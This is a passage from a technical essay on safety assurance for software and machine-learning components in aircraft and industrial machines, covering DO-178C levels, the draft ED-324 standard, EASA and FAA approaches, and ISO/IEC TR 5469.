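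Assessors cannot argue from freedom from faults for most learned components. A network that misreads even one image in its test set is known to be imperfect, so its prior probability of perfection is zero. A clean test record helps little, because engineers usually justify 95% confidence by understanding the design and checking it against its requirements, and a trained network is too opaque for that. An assessor could still state a belief about the network's failure probability, such as 90% confidence that it is below 10⁻³, but at present the main evidence for that belief would be more testing.

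## What software levels have achieved in service

Aviation adopted software levels without evidence that they would make dangerous errors rare enough, so the case for copying them depends on how aircraft have performed since. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state that record at its strongest, writing that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, the step in which engineers establish that a system meets its specification and safety requirements. The methods are nonetheless "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing. They attribute the failures that did occur to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.

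Daniels and Tudor make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They know of no airliner destroyed in passenger service in an accident that anyone has attributed to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements. There were 27,012 commercial jets in service when they wrote. They accept that software contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets.

### Accidents with correct code

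On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs carried weight. In the landing gear example, the programmer wrote the same rule by mistake, and Level A tests exposed it. Those tests would not have exposed it at Warsaw, because the rule was part of the requirements.

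In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson gives a simplified account in which the software waited for the wheels to turn, but they did not because the aircraft was aquaplaning. He thinks the designers might have noticed the flaw if they had written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground, rather than the signals that usually indicate it.

Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo on 17 July 2007. One of its two thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. Daniels and Tudor report that the requirements prevented either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or reverse.

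The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, follow the same pattern. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically trim the aircraft nose-down, relying on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Daniels and Tudor say that the software implemented its requirements correctly, but that those requirements made it apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious case, in which nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

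The grade that engineers give such a hazard can affect the design more than the code. If they grade unwanted nose-down trim as major because they expect the crew to recognise and correct it, it is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, the software needs only Level C, and a single faulty sensor is allowed to cause it. If they grade it as catastrophic, the limit is ten thousand times stricter and the software needs Level A. A single sensor failure must also not be able to cause it, however rarely the sensor fails.

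The extra checks at Level A mostly compare the code with its requirements, and code like MCAS's would pass them. The ban on single failures is more useful because it forces designers to add something like a second sensor, but it applies only to conditions that somebody has recognised as catastrophic. A higher software level could not have corrected a mistake in the hazard assessment, however Boeing graded a false MCAS command.

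The assumption about the crew matters as much as the grade. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends treating people as parts of the system. If a system is safe only when its operators act in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so, according to the report. Aviation's safety analyses include no such estimate.

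### Two failures of flight control computers

The computers kept working in those accidents, but on 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the crew had no ground spoilers, reverse thrust or automatic braking. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

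The A330's record gives a rough idea of the size of a rate like s, the missing software term in the elevator example. Its software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other failure of this kind. If each flight lasted three hours, one failure in that time is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly forty times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

A single event supports only a very loose estimate, and this one happened on the ground and hurt nobody, so the aircraft did not necessarily exceed any limit. The event also does not contradict the claims about accidents. But the aircraft would have overrun a slightly shorter runway, and there had been no sign of the problem in millions of uneventful flights.

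Some failures are never recorded. Ashmore and colleagues describe a rigorously developed military aircraft, with dozens in service, whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls carried it through, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers found out only because a weapons test had required extra telemetry.

The largest recent case began on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a crew command. According to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*, the aircraft diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) attributes the event to a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of elevator and aileron computer running software version L104. Airbus said publicly that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the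 flight controls needed.

On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft flew again. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the number of aircraft at more than 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) required the same change.

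EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July. The agency wrote that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. That would be a catastrophic failure condition, and software able to cause it would normally need Level A. EASA still cites only a preliminary assessment by Airbus and calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

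If Airbus's explanation is right, the event combined random and systematic failure. Radiation strikes at random, but every computer of that type running L104 had the same weakness. The initial remedy was to install L103+, an older version judging by its number. It is still unclear whether the code violated a requirement to tolerate corrupted data or whether nobody had written an adequate requirement, so the event is not yet evidence for or against the claim that software meets its specification.

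### How much credit the levels deserve

The service record is good by any standard that testing before service could apply. If airliners have flown, for illustration, a billion hours with software developed under DO-178B or its successor, the absence of any hull loss from a coding error would support, with 95% confidence, an average rate of such losses below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour from all coding errors combined. But this rate is an average over many aircraft and programs, and it cannot show how many crashes there would have been if the software had had to meet fewer objectives.

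The National Research Council's committee judged the correlation between process and quality too weak for a good software process to count as evidence of dependability. Factory inspectors can sample some of many identical items and infer the quality of the rest, but software engineers rarely make the same program twice. The committee wanted developers to state exactly what they claimed for a system and to support each claim with evidence about that system, usually by combining tests with analysis. Developers would still need a rigorous process, partly to show that the software in service is the same software that engineers analysed and tested.

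Jackson, who drew heavily on the committee's work, applied its doubts to DO-178B. He called modified condition/decision coverage extremely costly and wrote that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. The landing gear example shows that tests for this coverage can catch a real mistake. Still, Jackson's doubt applies to one of only two objectives that Level A, the strictest level, adds to Level B.

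Stronger evidence would require better failure data. Jackson compared software with cars, for which US authorities record every fatal accident. Researchers have used such data to link the height and stiff chassis of pickup trucks to greater danger for other drivers. A similar study of software levels would need failure records for programs developed to different levels but used in similar conditions. Aviation provides few such comparisons, because the functions that need Level A software also tend to get the most redundancy.

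Aviation guidance sets demanding conditions for using service history to justify a single program. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, list the criteria in DO-178B, which include stable software, effective problem reporting and a relevant operating environment. They found that applying such records had proved "extremely problematic" in practice. A standards committee discussed how long a record each level should require but could not agree, partly because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some members did not consider mature. The fleet record that defenders of DO-178 cite would be hard to justify under the same criteria, because it pools many programs that developers kept changing and contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

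Other features of aviation may explain part of the record. At Taipei, a braking system that still worked and a trained crew prevented an accident after the computers had failed. In the A320 case, one reported incident led to changes across the fleet within weeks, which may have prevented further upsets. The industry also changes its methods slowly. DO-178C changed the core of DO-178B very little, and engineers designing a new airliner can start from requirements already tried in service on earlier aircraft.

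Redundancy explains less of the safety record than it first appears to, because computers that run the same program share its errors. Flight control computers have run identical software for many millions of flights, and it is hard to explain why coding errors have caused so few crashes unless careful development helped. Nobody knows how much each objective contributes, or whether a cheaper set would have worked as well.

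### The dispute over dissimilar software

The European regulator, EASA, and the US regulator, the FAA, have disagreed about whether this record justifies relying on levels alone. At a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, EASA said that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common failure that causes total loss of flight controls. It promoted dissimilar software, as in N-version programming, but insisted that it required independence and did not mandate this way of achieving it.

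Daniels and Tudor thought EASA's position was poorly founded. They traced it to a 2014 draft that the agency had never formally issued. The draft relied on a 2006 paper by certification authorities' software specialists, who had since withdrawn it. That paper cited three studies by Littlewood and colleagues, but Daniels and Tudor argued that the studies did not support EASA's conclusion.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program share errors. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, in which versions written in different languages were more diverse. The benefit of using several versions shrank as each one became more reliable, which is discouraging for aviation, where each version is already very reliable. However, hobbyists wrote the programs in the 2006 analysis,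 and students wrote those in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

A 1985 experiment tested a different arrangement on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. The program checked the result of each important step and, if it was unacceptable, went back and tried an alternative piece of code. This adequately handled 165 of 222 potential failures (74%). Professional programmers wrote the software, but only to ordinary commercial standards.

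Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on how to address common mode errors in large aircraft. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* presents their findings. It distinguishes development assurance, which minimises the errors that remain in a design, from tolerance, which limits the harm if one of those errors appears in service. The authorities expect both and write that one "does not replace the other".

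EASA thus prevailed on the main point, with the FAA's agreement, but the authorities did not require dissimilar software. They treat it as one way of making a design diverse, and a limited one, because two programs written from the same specification share any error in it. Where possible, they prefer protection at a higher level of the design, such as a simpler backup function or a monitor that detects abnormal behaviour and switches to another control path. These measures can also protect against mistakes in requirements, which contributed to the accidents at Warsaw and São Paulo and to the 737 MAX crashes.

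Full tolerance may be impractical. The Certification Management Team compares the problem to a bursting engine, whose fragments could cut through several systems at once. Designers keep those systems apart, but an airframe does not always have enough room. For software, too, the authorities ask manufacturers to reduce exposure as far as is practical and justify what remains. Service history, extra testing and crew intervention can support that justification only in limited cases, and none counts as tolerance.

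The authorities also let engineers include development errors in a fault tree, but without assigning them probabilities. The fault tree in the elevator example could therefore have a branch for shared software, but s would still have no numerical value.

Each project still decides how much tolerance is enough, and the authorities call the assessment inherently subjective. The FAA completed new safety rules while the experts were finishing their work. The experts had not evaluated the rules, but expected them to make little difference and recommended checking this.

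### When levels have worked

Software levels have worked best where engineers understood the aircraft and its surroundings well enough to write sound requirements. Where they lacked that understanding, aircraft crashed even though the code was correct. Levels also worked well because engineers knew what the software was for and could trace the code back to its requirements, which gave reviewers and testers something to check it against. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Someone therefore had to work out how a failure would affect that aircraft before anyone could choose a level.

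Airliners also needed protection against the software errors that remained. Their designers provided backups that did not depend on the failed software, and trained crews could take over and usually had time to do so. Operators reported failures to organisations that could order a correction for every aircraft of the type. The China Airlines crew needed working brakes and a few seconds to use them. Protecting passengers on 6,000 other A320s depended on somebody reporting what had happened to one A320.

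## Neural networks in aircraft: trials under DO-178C and the draft standard ED-324

Aviation's software levels depend on engineers tracing each piece of code to the requirement it serves and measuring how much of the code their tests run, but these checks reveal little about a neural network. EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee on the problem in June 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. The committee has since been drafting a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

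### What DO-178C cannot check

In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee wrote that a learned model's design comes from data, and that people cannot directly understand that design or trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

The difficulty arises because training adjusts all the weights together, so no group of weights implements a particular requirement. If a network must recognise a sign in fog, reviewers cannot identify the weights that do so. In ordinary code, reviewers find unintended functions by looking for code that serves no requirement, but they cannot pick out such weights in a network.

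Test coverage fails for a different reason. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, with few branches. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a finding that one randomly chosen input can exercise 100% of the code. A network with random weights would run the same code as a trained one and get the same coverage score.

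DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables. Developers who use it must verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small tables but impossible for a large neural network, whose weights might otherwise fit the category.

### A runway-sign reader at Level D and Level C

The same paper nevertheless concludes that a neural network can meet every objective at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. The engineers write ordinary requirements for what the network must do, train it, and hand the trained network to the software team as a detailed design. Level D has no objectives for detailed design, so nobody has to trace the weights or measure their coverage. The engineers must still test the finished program against the ordinary requirements, but they can do this with a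 neural network. The result is due more to Level D's limited requirements for any program's design than to progress in understanding networks.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) then attempted Level C. Their system finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways in images from a forward-facing camera. If it only informs the pilots, Level D is enough. They assigned Level C to a version that could warn the crew or brake automatically when the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without clearance. A version that steered the aircraft by itself would need Level B or A.

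The system uses two networks with different architectures. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the networks' outputs. It withholds the result if the networks identify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little.

By the team's own assessment, which no authority has endorsed, the system fared as follows against 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D:

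| How the team dealt with the objective | Number |
|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 |
| Tested on the trained network, not on the final program in its target computer | 4 |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

Five of the 14 objectives that the team counted as met directly concern the detailed design, such as whether it complies with the requirements. The team could not read the design, so it relied on tests of the networks. The objectives in the last row include tracing the design to requirements and covering every statement in the code. The team offered no equivalent check for these, but argued that the monitor would catch an error in either network.

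That argument depends on how rarely both networks make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads one sign in 100. If their errors were independent, they would make the same mistake on at most one sign in 10,000. If a fifth of the first network's errors coincided with the same error in the second, the monitor would let through a wrong reading on one sign in 500. Knight and Leveson found shared errors of this kind in programs written independently by different people. The two networks also share a specification, which limits both to simulated images of the same three airports. Both could therefore misread signs in a condition that neither simulator renders realistically.

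The team chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from a rate of joint errors. The monitor divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any value from 0.32 upwards. This threshold is also lenient, since two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 0.33 and pass.

### Learning assurance

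The European regulator, EASA, is developing objectives for the training of neural networks. In 2020 and 2021 it published two reports on design assurance for neural networks, based on work with the company Daedalean. EASA also uses concept papers to explain what it expects of manufacturers before formal rules exist. The first followed in 2021, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the second issue to 6 March 2024.

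*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the approach from the point of view of three manufacturers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. The core of the approach is learning assurance. EASA defines it much as it defines development assurance, except that developers must find and correct errors in the learning process. The definition also requires the component to perform at a specified level and to generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

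Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The sign reader, which its developers compared with EASA's guidance, illustrates the steps.

The developers first define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component has to work. The sign reader's domain covers three US airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. At 20 knots, a taxiing aircraft would cross those 6 metres in about 0.6 seconds. Such a narrow domain makes the claims easier to support, but somebody has to ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within it.

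Developers next turn the domain into requirements for the data. EASA expects them to specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the images must be, and to check that the images meet those requirements. The sign-reader team tagged each image with the conditions it showed, so that reviewers could follow links between images and requirements. One set contained 552 images, including 48 in snow and 96 in fog. This restores some traceability between the requirements and the data, but not the weights.

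The tags also show that such a set covers its domain thinly. The sign reader's conditions, together with three ranges each for the camera's height and sideways offset, form 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of images. The set can include every condition separately and still contain no image of, say, a San Diego sign in fog at dusk from 16 metres.

During training, developers record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights. EASA prefers not to rely on the training software being correct. Developers who want certification credit for that software must qualify it. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the finished model.

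The developers then verify the trained model on data kept apart from training. They measure its performance, test how it responds to small disturbances in the input, and try to bound its error on new inputs. The sign reader's second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images. Even if the network had been tested on all 552 images and had read every one correctly, the result would only support an error probability below about 0.5% on simulated scenes, with 95% confidence.

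Finally, the developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. They often train it on powerful machines with software unsuitable for avionics, and the conversion can change the results slightly. EASA requires them to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The sign-reader team stopped before this step, so its four model-level results still need confirming on real equipment.

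According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only models that developers train with labelled examples before installation, and none that need Level A or B. The agency also does not allow a learned component to have a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. This rule appears to conflict with the sign-reader design, in which each network has only Level D because the other network and the monitor protect against its errors.

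EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act, and as a framework that could later extend across aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules cover AI that assists people or works jointly with them, and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to each part of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the first proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses to comments in September 2026. In June of that year, EASA had released another version of its concept paper, which extended the work to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

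### How loose a generalisation bound can be

One of EASA's objectives is for developers to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on how often a model will be wrong on new inputs from the same distribution as its data. Developers can calculate one from the training images or from a separate test set, and the two results can differ enormously.

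Take a single network chosen before anyone looks at the n images used to judge it. The chance that its observed error rate is lower than its true error probability by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses the network after seeing the images, however, and may pick one that happens to suit them. The bound must therefore hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of these, the chance that it fails for at least one is no more than N times as large. Setting N × e^(−2nε²) equal to α, the accepted risk of being wrong, gives

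ε = √((ln N − ln α) / 2n).

Consider a hypothetical image network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits. There are 2^8,000,000 possible sets of weights, so ln N is about 5.5 million. Suppose the developers train it on 100,000 images until it gets all of them right. For 95% confidence, −ln α is only about 3, and

ε = √(5,500,000 / 200,000) ≈ 5.2.

Under this bound, the network will be wrong on at most 520% of new images. The developers would need about 28 billion images to bring the figure down to 1%. A sharper formula, valid only for networks that make no training errors, would still require about 550 million. Mathematicians have derived tighter bounds that account for how training works, and some give usable figures for particular networks, but none comes near the error rates required for critical functions.

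A test set that played no part in training avoids most of this problem, because the network is already fixed and N is 1. Suppose the same network makes ten errors on 10,000 such images:

| Method | Upper limit on the error probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Formula above, from 100,000 training images without error | 520% |
| Formula above with N = 1, from the test set | 1.3% |
| Exact calculation for ten errors, from the test set | 0.17% |

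The exact calculation is the same kind of inference that nuclear engineers draw from simulated demands. When developers can check many of a component's outputs, it gives a far more useful figure than the bound from training. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet EASA's objective by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis. The MLEAP research project has been looking for practical ways to do this.

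Even at an error rate of 0.17%, a network reading ten images a second could misread about 61 images an hour. A major failure condition, which normally calls for Level C, may occur no more than 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If one misread image were enough to cause it, the error probability per image would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the developers would need about 11 billion test images without an error to show this. It would be more sensible to design the system to act only when several successive images agree, although a network that misreads one image of a sign will probably misread the next, because successive images look much alike.

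All these figures are reliable only if the aircraft meets the same distribution of scenes as the test set, so a precise bound for simulated fog may be badly wrong for real fog.

### ED-324: a level and an error rate

ED-324 would turn learning assurance into a standard that manufacturers could follow and regulators could recognise. It applies to a *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, assured as a single unit. Existing standards still govern the surrounding system and the software and hardware that implement the constituent.

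Engineers derive the constituent's assurance level from the aircraft's failure conditions, as they do for ordinary software. The first issue of the standard covers nothing above Level C, or the corresponding grades for ground equipment in air traffic control. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service. The effect of a failure determines which objectives apply and what evidence developers must produce, so Level C requires more than Level D. The committee warned in August 2025 that the number of objectives could still change.

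Stopping at Level C still allows some components whose failure could be fatal. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a catastrophic failure calls for Level A in a large passenger aircraft but may call for only Level C in many small general aviation aircraft. Private pilots could therefore be among the first to depend on a learned component whose failure would be catastrophic.

The learned component also gets a measured error rate. In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE call the draft "performance-based" and equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. They also say that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified", with or without known problems, or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent if the requirement includes the acceptable error rate. A model that is allowed to misread one sign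 in a hundred is then correct if tests show that it misreads no more than that.

System designers therefore set the component's permitted error rate, and the level determines how rigorously the developers must show that the component stays within it. Unlike IEC 61508, the slides do not pair each level with a number. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate Levels C and D with failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, but they call such allocations speculative.

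An accepted error rate also changes the calculation for the aircraft. In the elevator example, the analyst left out s, the failure rate of the shared software, because nobody could give it a value. If a requirement permits one wrong reading in a hundred, the analyst can no longer assume that careful development has removed wrong readings, and the surrounding system has to tolerate them at that rate. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the overall safety assessment process stays largely the same, but that engineers must account for the model's uncertainty wherever it interacts with conventional systems.

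ED-324 is behind schedule. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report later gave a target of the third quarter. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and use cases are due six months after that, so developers may have to apply the first issue without them.

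The delay matters to EASA because its proposed rules refer to the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worried that the standard would not be ready in time to support its rulemaking.

### The FAA wants evidence about the finished model

The FAA has taken a more gradual course. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, asks manufacturers to start with narrow functions of low criticality, work within existing certification processes, and propose new methods only where those processes are clearly inadequate. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before installation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA will at first approve only learned AI.

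In an early case, Collins Aerospace replaced a demanding calculation of the best cruising altitude with a compact neural network that advises the pilot. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function needed only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the data and training process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance and recorded it in an *issue paper*, which the FAA uses to settle a new certification question on a particular project.

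The choice of application made the case easier because the original algorithm can supply the correct altitude for as many test inputs as the engineers need. The developers of a sign reader have no such algorithm, so people or simulators must label their images.

The FAA's main complaint about ED-324 is that it concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the model that goes into the aircraft. The agency has told manufacturers that it expects requirements for six characteristics of each trained model, with evidence that the deployed system meets them:

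- how closely its outputs agree with the correct ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Most of these are quantities that engineers can measure on the finished product. In effect, the FAA wants a kind of evidence for learned components that it has never required for ordinary software. The National Research Council's committee asked for something similar for software in 2007, when it called for explicit claims about each system instead of trust in the process. The FAA and EASA both still use levels, however. Collins still had to meet Level D because its network was only one component of the software, and EASA also requires measured performance. The regulators differ mainly on whether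 the argument should rest more on the process or on the measurements.

The FAA intended the roadmap to evolve with experience, but it has not yet led to general certification rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says both regulators were still developing their guidance in 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

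### Guards in place of understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby object to trying to assure the learned component itself. Engineers who understand how a conventional design works infer that it has few remaining faults and will therefore rarely fail. Nobody understands a trained network comparably well. Bloomfield and Rushby consider careful training and data management good practice, but no substitute for that understanding.

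They would instead assume that the learned component will fail, and would add a conventional guard, developed to a high assurance level, that takes over when the component's actions become unsafe. For example, a learned controller may fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The safety argument then depends on the guard, so the network can remain opaque. An industry standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, already endorses this arrangement.

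Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it does not have to recognise other traffic. A guard for the sign reader might compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport and brake before a runway, without using the camera. It would not detect a temporary sign or a taxiway closure that the map does not show.

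Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need learned perception. A program can easily check whether a planned path would hit an obstacle, but only if it has the obstacle's position. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never determined where she was going. A guard that used the same perception would have made the same errors. A simpler guard that only brakes before a collision does not need that perception, but it misses other hazards and may stop the vehicle abruptly or without cause.

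For such cases they suggest several different perception systems and layers of protection. They accept that combining learned models tends to be more reliable than using one, but they know of no feasible way to show that the models fail independently. The two networks and monitor left the same gap in the sign reader's case for Level C.

The ED-324 statement of concerns begins with the opacity of neural networks. The draft standard therefore caps the assurance level, excludes models that learn in service and introduces the technology gradually, to keep the consequences of an unexpected error small. A guard's designers also need to know how often it will have to act, and learning assurance could supply that figure.

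The objection is weak at Level D, where DO-178C does not require engineers to understand the detailed design even of ordinary software. It is strongest at Levels A and B, which ED-324 leaves out and for which the committee has not agreed on any guidance. The dispute is therefore mainly about Level C. At that level, DO-178C requires traceability and coverage of the design, which the sign-reader team could not provide. Learning assurance offers traceable data and measured performance instead, but nobody has shown that these reveal as many dangerous errors in a network as the original checks do in code.

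The existing rules seem to allow Bloomfield and Rushby's design for functions whose failure would destroy an airliner. Under ARP4754's rule for independently developed parts, a conventional guard could be assured to Level A and a learned component to Level C under ED-324. EASA's initial policy may prevent this because it does not let the surrounding system lower the level required of a learned component, even where the guard needs no learned perception.

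## Integrity levels proposed for learned components in machines and cars

Makers of robots, chemical plants, trains and cars grade their safety functions under IEC 61508 or a standard based on it. Before they can use a neural network for one of these functions, somebody has to decide what each grade requires of the network.

The current IEC 61508 offers little guidance on learned components. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), its software tables recommend against AI from SIL 2 upwards, because AI may make a program harder to understand, predict and test. The relevant table entry is for AI that corrects faults, so it may not apply to a network that recognises people. Railways also use SILs, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they do not currently use AI where a high SIL is essential, such as for detecting an obstacle on the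 rails.

### Assigning a SIL to a neural network

Choosing an integrity level for a learned component is relatively easy. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box. Analysts ask what harm a wrong output could do, and the answer is the same whether the system uses a neural network or ordinary code.

Suppose that a camera and a neural network must stop a robot arm whenever a worker comes within reach, which happens about once an hour. If the arm fails to stop, it seriously injures the worker one time in ten. The owners will accept one serious injury in 1,000 years of operation, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The network may then fail dangerously at a rate of no more than

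1.1 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which falls in the band for SIL 1, the lowest level.

Developers seldom measure the failure rate of ordinary SIL 1 software, but they can count the network's mistakes. If it fails to detect one worker in a thousand, the arm will seriously injure somebody about every 14 months, and the network's failure rate is nearly 900 times the limit. Careful development could not justify a SIL 1 claim given that measurement. To show with 95% confidence that the network meets the limit, the developers would need about 2.6 million test approaches without a missed detection.

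### The grid in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring them. Its premise is that engineers have "a robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, but that learned components get their behaviour more from data than from a specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

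The report sorts AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automatic decisions | Network that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make automatic decisions | Diagnostic checks |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Offline design tool |
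| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Offline design tool |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controller that changes how often the safety system must act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Program isolated in a "sandbox" |

The technology class describes how fully existing safety standards cover the AI. They are sufficient for Class I, which may include a simple linear formula whose parameters engineers can check. For Class II they cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify extra methods that would reduce the risk enough. For Class III nobody knows of such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

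Developers then look up the combination of class and usage level in the grid. For Class I they apply the existing standards, and for Class II they add requirements suited to the usage level. For Class III the grid lists no acceptable method at levels A1 to C. At level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a model may continue to learn in service.

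The robot's network belongs at A1 because it decides by itself whether to stop the arm. It is Class II if its developers can identify methods that reduce the risk enough, and Class III otherwise. The developers therefore have to answer the hardest question, whether the available methods work, before they can place the network in the grid.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a second case, a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread. The model keeps operators informed, while a separate conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. Its designers placed it at level D. Level D is right if the shutdown works the same way whatever the model predicts. But if operators see a prediction and stop the leak before the shutdown system has to act, the model changes the demand on that system, which is TR 5469's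 example of level C. Moving the model from D to C would rule out learning in service and leave a Class III model without an accepted method.

Neither axis measures how bad an accident could be. A network at A1 might protect a worker's finger or a whole town, so engineers need a SIL as well as a position in the grid.

For Class II, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, such as robustness, then the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. An overall argument must connect those criteria to the level of risk that people will tolerate. For the robot, a limit on how often the network misjudges single pixels would be of little use until developers had worked out how such errors lead the network to overlook a worker.

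### ISO/IEC TS 22440

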